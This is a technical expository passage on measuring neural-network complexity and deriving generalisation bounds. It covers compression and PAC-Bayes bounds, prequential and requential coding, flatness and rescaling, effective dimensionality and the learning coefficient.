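Any code for writing functions down supplies a prior. In a prefix-free code, no codeword is the beginning of another. If L(h) is the length in bits of the codeword for h, random coin tosses spell it out with probability 2^(−L(h)). No sequence of tosses can begin with two different codewords, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. They are therefore a valid prior, and

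test error ≤ training error + √[ (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ]

An ordinary file of C bits needs about 2 log₂ C extra bits to mark where it ends, which usually makes little difference.

With 60,000 training examples and 95 percent confidence, the last term is about 0.30 for a network that compresses to 2,000 bytes, or 16,000 bits. If that network's training error is 2 percent, its test error is at most 32 percent. A million weights stored at 32 bits each give a term of about 13.6, which makes the bound vacuous. The term is below 1 only if the description takes less than about 2.9 bits per training example, and it falls to 0.1 only if the whole network fits into 216 bytes. The training error in the formula is that of the compressed network, so compression helps only if the network still fits the data afterwards.

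Unlike the VC bound, this bound can distinguish learning from memorising. If a network fits random labels from ten categories, anyone with the network and the images can recover all the labels, so the network's description almost always takes at least about 3.3 bits per example. The last term is therefore at least 1.07, and the bound is vacuous, as it should be. A network that fits the true labels by a simple rule may have a much shorter description.

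### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length of its shortest possible description, measured as the number of bits in the shortest program in some fixed programming language that outputs the object and then stops. No general method can compute K. Showing that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter program, including those still running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can always tell whether a program will ever stop.

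Upper bounds on K are easy to get, because a compressed file together with the program that unpacks it is itself a program that outputs the object. Any working code therefore gives an upper bound on K and a valid generalisation bound. Failure to compress an object does not show that its K is large. Ordinary compression programs detect no pattern in the digits of π, yet a short program can print as many of them as we like.

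Changing the programming language changes K by at most the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Wilson estimates this at kilobytes, which is negligible for a language model but not for the 2,000-byte network above. In practice, the researcher fixes the language, the architecture and the unpacking program before seeing the data, and the bound then excludes the bits needed to describe them.

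Kolmogorov complexity is also linked to the size of a network's weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) considers one type of network that can output any string s. The paper measures weight size by raising the absolute value of each weight to a fixed power p ≥ 1 and summing the results. As K(s) grows, the smallest sum among networks that output s approaches a constant times K(s)/log₂ K(s). No general method can therefore compute this smallest sum either.

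### From one network to a distribution

Writing down every weight exactly uses more bits than necessary if nearby values work just as well. Suppose a weight can take any of 1,024 values, all equally likely under the prior, and 64 of them give equally good predictions. Specifying one value takes 10 bits, but specifying only that the value is one of those 64 takes 4 bits.

PAC-Bayes bounds make use of this saving. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". These bounds replace the trained network with a distribution Q over networks, the posterior, and each prediction comes from a network drawn at random from Q. Instead of the number of bits in one description, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from the prior P:

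KL(Q‖P) = average of ln( Q(h)/P(h) ) over networks h drawn from Q

In the example, this is ln(1,024/64), or 4 bits. The divergence is zero if Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on networks that the prior makes unlikely. In one standard form of the bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

average test error ≤ average training error + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ) + 2) / (2m − 1) ]

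If Q puts all its probability on one network h, KL(Q‖P) equals ln(1/P(h)), and the result is almost the same as the countable-hypothesis bound. PAC-Bayes bounds have many other versions, some of them tighter in particular settings. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), for example, uses a Catoni-style bound.

### The first useful guarantees

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used PAC-Bayes to compute non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. According to Wilson, their bounds were informative for networks trained on MNIST but vacuous when the labels were noisy. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained tighter bounds by using networks whose weights compress well. For one network with millions of parameters, they guaranteed with 95 percent probability that its error on CIFAR-10 was at most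 16.6 percent. Researchers disagree about whether a tight bound also explains why a network generalises.

Language models raise two further problems. First, their loss on a token has no upper limit, because it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token. Lotfi and colleagues solved this in 2024 by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing, which keeps every token's probability away from zero. Second, the tokens in a text are not independent. If each document counts as one example, a modern model has hundreds of times more parameters than examples. Lotfi and colleagues still got non-vacuous bounds, but only by compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which ruined their performance. Later that year, they moved to a bound that treats each token as an example.

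### Compute-optimal language models

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, improved the token-level bound. They studied models that get the lowest loss from a given computing budget, which takes about 20 training tokens per parameter at any scale. If N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and b the number of bits that store each parameter, the length of the description per training token is approximately

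C = (N/D) × b × ln 2

The unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. With high probability,

expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

The terms have the following meanings:

- **C ln V** is usually the largest term. V is the number of different tokens, so ln V is the loss from guessing uniformly.
- **Σ√C** depends on Σ, a measure of how far the loss on each token departs from what the model's own probabilities imply.
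- **√(2C)** is the price of mixing in uniform guesses.
- **The quantisation gap** is the increase in training loss from rounding the weights to b bits.

Finzi and colleagues suggest as typical values a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per parameter, and 0.1 for both Σ and the quantisation gap. C is then about 0.10, and the four terms are about 1.1, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the guaranteed loss is therefore about 3.7, compared with 10.8 for guessing uniformly. The bound is far from vacuous but still loose, since the gap of 1.7 nats corresponds to giving the correct token, on average, about a fifth of the probability implied by the training loss.

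The main improvement over the earlier token-level bound is that the largest term is proportional to C instead of √C. Finzi and colleagues got this from a new inequality that accounts for how much the loss varies, whereas the earlier one used only the loss's largest possible value.

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and 70 million to 12 billion parameters, after rounding the weights to 4 bits. They left out the largest model because it did not work after rounding. The bound, Σ and the quantisation gap all fell as the models grew, but the two largest terms stayed the same because N/D and b were fixed.

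The expected loss in this bound measures how well the model would predict each next token if that token were drawn again, with the training text kept as context. It therefore applies to new continuations of the training text, not directly to new documents.

### Coding the training run

The largest terms shrink only if the description grows more slowly than the number of parameters. A network contains hardly any information before training, since its architecture and a random seed are enough to recreate it. Everything else comes from the data, so one can describe a trained network by describing its training data.

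Prequential coding does this with a sender and a receiver who start with identical copies of an untrained model. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the model's probabilities, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train their copies on the batch, which keeps them identical, and go on to the next one. If P_t is the model before batch X_t, the total is

code length = Σ −log₂ P_t(X_t)

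This is the area under the loss curve. At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained model, although the sender has transmitted no weights.

Most of those bits describe the data. To estimate how many describe the model, researchers subtract the number of bits that the final model would need to encode the same data. Suppose that the loss after k tokens is E + B/k^β, as in a typical scaling law. The constant E cancels, leaving

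Σ B/k^β − D × B/D^β ≈ B × β/(1 − β) × D^(1 − β)

With Finzi and colleagues' value of 0.37 for β, training on ten times as many tokens puts only about 4.3 times as much information into the model. In the Pythia models, the estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. It was above 4 bits per parameter throughout the range they tested, but the trends suggest that it would fall below 4 bits for models with more than about 20 billion parameters. The subtraction gives only an estimate, because it doesn't produce a message from which anyone could rebuild the model.

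In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same difference, which they call regret, predicts the generalisation gap. They trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different depths, batch sizes and amounts of regularisation. The correlation between regret and the gap was 0.92, while an earlier estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of at most 0.25. In 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, the correlation between regret and the gap was again above 0.9.

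The correlation is high partly because of how the regret is defined. Each block of data is unseen test data until the model trains on it, so the regret is close to an average of test losses minus the final training loss. Yang and colleagues also derive a generalisation bound, but it gives no usable guarantee. It includes a term for describing which examples were in the training set, and for deterministic training this term alone is large enough to allow a test error of 100 percent.

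### Requential coding

Prequential coding wastes bits because it reproduces the exact training data, including everything unpredictable in it. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, avoid this by training the model on text that it generates itself. The model that the code describes is the student. A second model, the teacher, trains on real data and determines which of the student's samples the student learns from. Each step works as follows:

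1. The student generates a numbered series of possible batches, using a random number generator whose seed both sender and receiver know.
2. The sender picks one of these batches by a rule that makes the result a random draw from the teacher's distribution, and transmits its number.
3. The receiver, who has an identical copy of the student, regenerates that batch from its number.
4. Both copies of the student train on the batch.

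The receiver never needs the teacher or the real data. If Q_t is the teacher and P_t the student at step t, the expected cost of a step is at most

KL(Q_t‖P_t) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Q_t‖P_t)) + 5.21 bits

For large batches, the last two terms are negligible, so the code length is the total divergence between teacher and student over the run.

For example, suppose that the student assigns heads a probability of 50 percent and the teacher assigns it 60 percent. Encoding a particular sequence of a million tosses with the student's probabilities takes a million bits. Sending some typical sequence from the teacher takes only about 29,000 bits, because the KL divergence is 0.029 bits per toss. If the two models agreed, sending such a sequence would take close to zero bits, however random the tosses were.

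| Code | What it records | What makes it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded weights | Every parameter | More parameters |
| Prequential | The exact training data | More data, and less predictable data |
| Requential | Which self-generated batches to train on | More disagreement between teacher and student |

The teacher must stay ahead of the student without moving too far from it. Qiu and colleagues start both models from the same weights and smooth the teacher by averaging its recent weights. They also occasionally reset the teacher to the student's current weights, then pause the student's training while they train the teacher on real data until it regains its former loss. This usually leaves the teacher as accurate as before but closer to the student.

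The first tests of the method used transformers with 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens of text or image data. The method needed between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as the prequential code. Its total was less than 4 bits per parameter, while the prequential code used more than 32, making it longer than the raw weights.

### Larger models with shorter descriptions

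Qiu and colleagues then compared models of different sizes at the same loss. As the number of parameters grew about a hundredfold, the number of bits needed to reach a given loss fell. Larger models learn more from each token, so they reach that loss with less training and less total disagreement. An ensemble of eight models, which averages their predictions, also needed fewer bits than one model to reach the same loss, despite having eight times as many parameters.

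The comparison does not control for computation. Decoding a larger model takes more computing power, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of the saving. They suggest that small models might compress further if the decoder could use a larger model to encode their training data.

The shorter codes also tighten the bound that Finzi and colleagues derived. With 2 billion characters of web text, the guaranteed loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the model grew from 1.7 to 247 million parameters. The bound also improved with scale when the data grew with the model, at 20 tokens per parameter. It was tighter than a bound based on 4-bit weights, even assuming that rounding doesn't reduce accuracy. At 247 million parameters, the guaranteed gap on web text was 0.26 nats. This is not directly comparable with the earlier bound's 1.7 nats, which applies to a vocabulary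 of 50,000 tokens rather than 96 characters.

The gap shrank because, excluding the smallest models, the number of bits per parameter fell as a power of model size. If this trend continues beyond about a billion parameters, the guaranteed gap will approach zero. Finzi and colleagues had predicted this from the prequential estimate, but requential coding provides an actual code, so the bounds for the models tested are rigorous.

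Repeated data has the opposite effect. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model for several epochs on 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the complexity terms rose faster, so the bound was lowest after about one epoch and then gradually worsened. This amounts to a prediction of growing overfitting, but because the bound is only an upper limit, it does not show when measured test loss will start to rise. The code also gets longer with every training step, even if the model forgets some of what it learned, so its length may overstate how much a model retains after many epochs.

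Requential coding also has practical limits. The code describes only the student, which is distilled from the teacher. Applying the method to an existing model therefore requires training a new student to imitate it, and the guarantee covers only that student. Rounding can be applied to finished weights, but requential coding needs a full training run with about 2.3 times the usual computation. Sending the model would take far longer, because the number of batches the sender must try grows exponentially with the divergence. Qiu and colleagues therefore calculate the code's length without producing the code, which is enough for a bound. They also use this length to measure epiplexity, the amount of information in a dataset that a model can learn.

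### Guarantees for fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning allows much shorter descriptions because, if the original model is fixed in advance, only the change to its weights needs to be described. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) used this in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* to bound the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter language model after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

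They first trained a teacher with an ordinary LoRA adapter, then trained a student to imitate it, using an adapter with very few trainable parameters, and rounded each parameter to one of five values. The bound requires the answer to be a fixed function of the input, but a language model's answers are partly random. They therefore treated the random numbers used to generate an answer as part of the input.

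The student kept 84 to 97 percent of the teacher's performance in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. In mathematics, with 456,285 training problems, the complexity penalty was 7 or 8 points, which corresponds to an adapter of roughly one kilobyte. Training the small adapter directly, without a teacher, lowered the guarantees by 15 percent on average.

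The bound applies only to new problems from the same source as the training problems. It also requires the original model to be independent of the training problems, which is hard to check when they come from public datasets that the model may already have been trained on.

### Estimating complexity from the weights

Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) try to estimate Kolmogorov complexity directly from a network's weights in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*. They round the weights to whole numbers and write them in binary. They put the first digits of all the weights into one grid, the second digits into another, and so on, then cut each grid into 4 × 4 blocks. They look up each block's complexity in a table, which rates a block as simpler the more often small, randomly chosen programs produce it. To estimate the complexity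 of the whole network, they sum these values, counting repeated blocks for less.

In small image classifiers, this estimate fell during training and rose again when the network began to overfit. During grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later, the estimate stayed high until test loss fell. In 100 pretrained models, only the leading binary digits of the weights were less complex than random ones, which may help explain why rounding often does little harm. But the table covers only small blocks, so the method misses larger patterns. The method also treats the grids as independent, and it measures the weights rather than the function they compute. Because it yields no working code, its estimates cannot be used in a generalisation bound.

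## Measuring complexity by perturbing inputs, labels and weights

Researchers can gauge a trained network's complexity by slightly changing its inputs, training labels or weights and measuring the response, because a simple function usually responds little to small changes. The results are usually single numbers with no guarantee, and some depend on how the function is parameterised as well as on the function itself.

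### Changing the inputs

A classifier turns an input x into a probability pᵢ for each class i. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives Jᵢⱼ = ∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ, which give the rate at which the probability of class i changes with pixel j. Its Frobenius norm is

‖J(x)‖ = √( Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ² )

If we add independent random noise with a small standard deviation s to every pixel, the root-mean-square change in the probabilities is about s‖J(x)‖. With a norm of 2 and s = 0.01, the change is about 0.02. Averaging the norm over test images gives a measure of effective complexity that needs no labels.

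The product of spectral norms in the margin bounds limits the network's response to perturbations at every possible input, whereas the average Jacobian norm describes the response at realistic inputs. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with the function x³ sin x, which looks more complicated than x but is practically constant between −0.01 and 0.01, where it never exceeds 10⁻⁸.

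They trained thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets, with up to 65 layers and up to 65,536 units per layer. Most comparisons included only networks that classified every training image correctly, so differences in training accuracy could not explain the results. Networks with smaller Jacobian norms tended to generalise better. Random labels and full-batch training, which uses all the examples for every update, were associated with larger norms and worse generalisation. Training on shifted copies of the images was associated with smaller norms and better generalisation. The norm also helped predict which test images a network would misclassify.

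Novak and colleagues also followed the networks' response along closed curves through three MNIST training digits. Their output was much more stable near the digits than between them. The researchers counted how often a curve crossed from one linear region to another, but this count did not predict generalisation as well as the Jacobian norm.

The norm depends partly on the network's confidence, because small changes to the input hardly move the probabilities when the network is almost certain of its answer. The derivatives of the raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, predicted test performance less well. Novak and colleagues warn that the link may not hold in tasks such as weather forecasting, where the right answer may be sensitive to small changes. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extended the finding to convolutional networks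 and reported that sensitivity predicts test loss even before training.

### Changing the labels

A label affects a network only through training, so measuring its influence means changing it, training again and seeing how far the prediction moves. Jianming Ye based a measure on this in 1998, the generalised degrees of freedom:

GDF = Σᵢ ∂E[ŷᵢ] / ∂μᵢ

where μᵢ is the expected label of training example i and E[ŷᵢ] is the average prediction for that example after training.

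In least squares, this equals the number of coefficients. If X is the matrix of inputs, with one row per example and p independent columns, the predictions are ŷ = Sy with S = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. The derivative of ŷᵢ with respect to yᵢ is the diagonal entry Sᵢᵢ, so

GDF = trace(S) = trace((XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX) = p

because moving a matrix from one end of a product to the other does not change the trace. If the model is a single constant, for example, its prediction is the average label. Raising one label by 1 raises the average by 1/n, and the n examples together give 1.

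The definition also works for methods that have no coefficients to count. Averaging the labels of the k nearest training points, including the point itself, has n/k degrees of freedom. A model that fits whatever labels it is given exactly has n degrees of freedom, regardless of its number of parameters or how well it predicts. The measure therefore cannot distinguish a network that has learned a pattern from one that has memorised its labels, if both interpolate.

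Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, adapted the measure to yes-or-no labels by flipping a few labels at a time and retraining. Their networks had one hidden layer, and their 200 examples had labels unrelated to the inputs.

| Inputs | Hidden units | Parameters | GDF, weak weight decay (0.01) | GDF, stronger weight decay (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
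| 2 yes-or-no | 2 | 9 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 yes-or-no | 10 | 41 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 continuous | 10 | 41 | 39.1 | 6.6 |
| 8 yes-or-no | 10 | 101 | 124.2 | 59.3 |
| 8 continuous | 10 | 101 | 178.4 | 116.4 |

Two yes-or-no inputs have only four combinations, so a network can make at most four different predictions, however many units it has. With continuous inputs, the same 41 parameters gave about ten times as many degrees of freedom. The largest network had more degrees of freedom than parameters, because training can reposition its units to fit a changed label. When a label changed, this network's prediction for that example moved 89 percent as far on average.

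An alternative estimate based on cross-validation gave 404 effective parameters for this network, twice the number of examples, and varied far more between repetitions. Zhou and Landsittel found that the two methods agreed only when the model described the data well. The drawback of GDF is the amount of computation it requires. A single estimate took 1,000 training runs when they flipped 20 labels at a time, and 20,000 when they flipped one.

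### Similarity between features

Changing one label also moves the predictions for other inputs. How far it moves them depends on how similar the inputs look to the model, and Allerbo and Schön use this similarity to define complexity. Suppose the model is f(x; θ) = θ·φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of features, such as the powers of x in a polynomial. Their feature-similarity complexity is

FC = 1 − average of [ φ(x)·φ(x′) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(x′)‖) ]²

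over pairs of inputs x and x′. The quantity in brackets is the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors. If every input has the same features, the complexity is 0, and the model can produce only constants. If the features of different inputs are all at right angles, the complexity is 1, and fitting one input puts no restriction on the prediction for another.

Weighting the powers of x so that φ(x)·φ(x′) = (1 + xx′)^M gives polynomials of degree M a complexity of 1 − 2^(−M) for the pair of inputs 0 and 1. The complexity rises from 0 for constants to 0.5 for straight lines and 0.998 for degree 9.

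The parameters θ do not appear in the formula for feature-similarity complexity (FC), so FC is a property of the model class on the given inputs. A penalty on large weights changes θ and can make the learned function very smooth, but it does not change the features. Allerbo and Schön show this with two smooth regression models, one of which can follow finer detail but is penalised more heavily. That model has the higher FC but fewer degrees of freedom, which describe the fitted function.

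The separation is less clean for neural networks, whose features change during training. Allerbo and Schön take φ(x) to be the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. They then average the complexity over training, giving more weight to steps that reduce the loss more. The result depends on the training run as well as the architecture.

### Sharp and flat minima

Training ends, ideally, at a minimum of the training loss L. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ, and a small change δ in the weights at a minimum raises the loss by about

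½ δᵀHδ

The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures in its principal directions. Two common measures of sharpness are the largest eigenvalue, which gives the curvature in the steepest direction, and the trace, which gives the average response to random noise in the weights.

The weights at a flat minimum can be described in fewer bits than those at a sharp one. If the curvature along one weight is h, an error of size e in that weight raises the loss by he²/2, so the largest tolerable error is proportional to 1/√h. Cutting the curvature by a factor of 100 lets us round the weight ten times as coarsely, which saves log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber used this argument in the 1990s to explain why flat minima should generalise well.

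Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) revived the idea in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches containing a tenth of the training set. To measure sharpness, they let each weight θᵢ change by up to 0.001(|θᵢ| + 1), searched for the highest loss within that range, and expressed the increase as a percentage of 1 plus the original loss.

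| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Training accuracy was nearly the same for both batch sizes. The large-batch minima were steep in only about 5 percent of the dimensions and fairly flat in the rest.

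These results do not show that sharpness caused the worse test accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose more than 160-fold but accuracy barely changed. Keskar and colleagues also found that data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and two other remedies narrowed the accuracy gap but still led to fairly sharp minima. According to the 2021 survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations*, later researchers traced the gap to the smaller number of weight updates in large-batch training and closed it by adjusting that number.

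### The rescaling objection

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised the more basic objection that rescaling the weights on either side of a ReLU unit can make a minimum as sharp as we like without changing the function or the path norm.

The smallest two-layer network shows how. Let f(x) = aσ(wx) with positive weights a and w, and train it on one example, x = 1 and y = 1, with loss (aw − 1)². Every pair with aw = 1 is a minimum and computes the same function, max(0, x). The curvature is 2w² along a and 2a² along w, and the largest eigenvalue and the trace are both

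2(a² + w²)

This is 4 when a = w = 1 and 200.02 when a = 0.1 and w = 10, although both settings give the same predictions.

The argument from description length still holds after the rescaling, because *a* needs a step ten times finer, which adds 3.3 bits, but *w* can use one ten times coarser, which saves 3.3 bits. However, the trace and the largest eigenvalue fail as stand-ins for description length. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey, makes a similar point about PAC-Bayes arguments, noting that a change of parameters can change the flatness but doesn't change the KL divergence.

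### Corrected measures of flatness

One remedy is to multiply each curvature by the size of the weights concerned. In the example, w² times the curvature along w is 2(aw)² = 2 for every choice of a and w. Relative flatness, which Henning Petzka and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies this idea to a whole layer:

κ = Σ (wₛ·wₜ) × trace(Hₛₜ), summed over all pairs of units s and t

where wₛ holds the incoming weights of unit s and Hₛₜ is the part of the Hessian for the weights of s and t. Despite the name, larger values mean a sharper minimum. The Fisher–Rao norm instead combines the weights with the gradients of the loss, so layer-by-layer rescaling cancels out there too.

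Some recent evidence favours relative flatness. In *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026) derive an exact formula for it in a common type of convolutional network and report that it correlates strongly with generalisation. They also describe an earlier experiment on grokking, in which networks took much longer to generalise when a penalty kept them away from flat solutions.

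But grokking experiments of this kind used a simpler stand-in for relative flatness, as Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, points out. For one example, with last-layer weights W, inputs h to that layer and predicted probabilities p, the stand-in is

‖W‖² ‖h‖² (1 − Σ pᵢ²)

Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the scores equally, so the probabilities and the exact relative flatness stay the same, but the stand-in can grow without limit. Even the standard convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles the stand-in on average, compared with weights that average to zero across the classes. In 45 paired tests, Opazo compared networks that computed the same function but differed by a large shift of this kind. After one training step with the ordinary stand-in as a penalty, their predictions no longer matched. The grokking experiments therefore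 changed something other than a property of the learned function, which weakens them as evidence that flatness causes generalisation. Subtracting the average weights first removes the problem.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) present opposing evidence in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 under several conditions, starting each condition's ten runs from the same ten sets of weights. One condition used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights.

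| Training | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0% | 0.03 | 35 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The most accurate networks were the sharpest by both measures, and even SAM, which was designed to find flat minima, made networks sharper. But on the harder TinyImageNet dataset, SAM on its own improved accuracy and slightly lowered the Fisher–Rao norm. Among networks trained without regularisation, those at flatter minima still tended to have smaller generalisation gaps.

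Differences in confidence may explain part of the table. The factor 1 − Σpᵢ² falls to zero as a network's predicted probability for one class approaches 1. The unregularised networks had fitted their training images completely, while those trained with augmentation had not. A network can be at a very flat minimum because it has memorised its training data and predicts the labels with high confidence.

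Mason-Williams and colleagues prefer another explanation, that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function the task requires. They trained small networks to separate points on two circles, one inside the other. As they narrowed the gap between the circles, both measures rose, even though every network classified all the test points correctly.

Theoretical results are also mixed. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found that flatness provably implies generalisation in some two-layer ReLU networks, but that in others some of the flattest solutions generalise badly. In some of these other networks, algorithms that minimise sharpness still found solutions that generalise.

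### Effective dimensionality

Another remedy is to count the directions in which the loss is curved instead of adding up the curvatures. If h₁, h₂, … are the eigenvalues of the Hessian and α is the strength of the weight decay, the effective dimensionality, or soft rank, is

Σᵢ hᵢ / (hᵢ + α)

A direction with curvature far above α adds nearly 1 to the sum, and one with curvature far below α adds nearly 0. The sum is therefore roughly the number of directions in which the data, rather than the penalty, determine the weights. In linear regression with a squared penalty on the weights, the sum equals the generalised degrees of freedom.

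Rescaling hardly affects the sum when α is small. In the two-weight example with α = 0.01, the sum is 0.998 before rescaling and 0.99995 afterwards. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, add that weight decay also answers the objection. The penalty depends on the size of the weights, so a rescaled network is generally no longer at a minimum of the penalised loss.

They proved that, under certain conditions, the expected gap between test and training loss approaches the effective dimensionality divided by the number of examples. The main condition is that the network is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. In tests with three small architectures on three image datasets, the gap's rank correlation was 0.84 with effective dimensionality, 0.28 with the trace and 0.08 with the largest eigenvalue. The estimate became less reliable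 as networks overfitted, because the gap also depends on how confident a network is when it is wrong, which cannot be estimated from the training data.

Takeuchi's information criterion, a related measure, accounts for noise as well as curvature. It estimates the gap as trace(H⁻¹C)/n, where C measures how much the gradient varies between examples. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) tested the criterion on more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures. The criterion correlated with the gap in networks that were probably close to the neural tangent kernel regime, in which networks are so wide that their features hardly change during training. The correlation disappeared outside that regime.

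### The learning coefficient

The criterion fails there because its derivation assumes a regular model, in which different parameters give different functions and the loss curves upward in every direction around the best parameters. Neural networks are singular models, which break these conditions. Naganuma and colleagues note that Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory suits neural networks better. This theory measures complexity with the learning coefficient λ, also called the real log canonical threshold.

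The coefficient describes how much room there is around a minimum. As ε shrinks, the share of weight settings with a loss within ε of the minimum falls roughly as ε^λ. Two examples with weights u and v between −1 and 1 show what this means:

- **Two ordinary parameters.** If the loss is u² + v², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε. The area is proportional to ε¹, so λ = 1.
- **Two parameters that enter only as a product.** If the loss is (uv)², the settings with a loss below ε form a cross along the two axes, with area 4√ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). Apart from the logarithm, this is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2 at the origin.

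For ε = 0.0001, the disc covers 0.008 percent of the square and the cross covers 5.6 percent. In the second example, the Hessian at the origin is zero, so the effective dimensionality is also zero, even though the loss rises in most directions. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, and a singular model with the same number of parameters can have a much smaller λ.

The coefficient enters through the free energy, which is −ln of the probability that a model gives to its n training examples, averaged over all weight settings. For large n it is approximately

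nL + λ log n

where L is the loss per example at the minimum. This is a description length in nats. The first term encodes the data and the second the model, because weights with a loss within about 1/n of the minimum take up a share of roughly n^(−λ) of all settings.

A Bayesian learner favours the region of weights with the lowest free energy. Suppose one region's loss is 0.01 higher than another's, but its λ is 50 lower. With 10,000 examples, the higher loss adds 100 nats to its free energy and the lower λ subtracts 461, so the learner favours this simpler region. With 100,000 examples, the higher loss adds 1,000 nats and the lower λ subtracts 576, so the learner favours the more accurate region. Gradient descent is not Bayesian, and it is an open question whether it makes the same trade-off.

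Nobody can compute λ exactly for a language model. In 2023, Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed estimating it around the trained weights θ*. Their method takes many small gradient steps with added random noise, while a weak pull keeps the weights near θ*. The estimate is

λ̂ = (n / ln n) × [average loss along the way − loss at θ*]

This again measures how the loss responds to changes in the weights, but the noise moves the weights further in flat directions than in steep ones, so an ordinary parameter contributes 1/2 whatever its curvature.

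In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimate during the training of a small language model with two attention layers. It changed in distinct stages, which coincided with changes in what the model could do. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then common longer phrases, and later formed the attention heads that let it continue a sequence seen earlier in the text. George Wang and colleagues varied the weights of only one attention head at a time, and found that the estimate changed differently over training for heads with different functions.

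In 2025, Einar Urdshals and colleagues compared the estimate with the compressibility of the Pythia language models. The two were closely correlated, as expected from the link with description length. Such comparisons require care because the estimate depends on the step size, the length of the run and the strength of the pull towards θ*. The pull depends on distances between weights, so rescaling a network can change the estimate without changing λ.

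## Which measures predict generalisation when tested

Most of the evidence for these measures comes from experiments with one or two measures on a limited range of networks, so choosing between them requires common tests. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) sets out three requirements for a good measure. It should be lower for networks that learn true labels than for networks that memorise random ones. It should fall as networks get wider, if the wider networks generalise better. And if two training algorithms both fit the training data perfectly but reach different test errors, it should be lower for the network with the lower test error.

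The number of parameters fails all three requirements, because it rises with width and does not depend on the labels or the training algorithm. The width requirement reflects experiments such as those in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014), where larger networks with one hidden layer generalised better on small samples of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The paper suggests that extra units may allow solutions of lower complexity.

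The easiest requirement for a measure to meet is distinguishing true labels from random ones. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* compares several measures on an image classifier, and all were higher for random labels. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) derives another measure that clearly separates the two cases but does not depend on width, so it cannot explain why wider networks do better. True and random labels are extreme cases, and a measure that separates them may still be useless for comparing ordinary networks.

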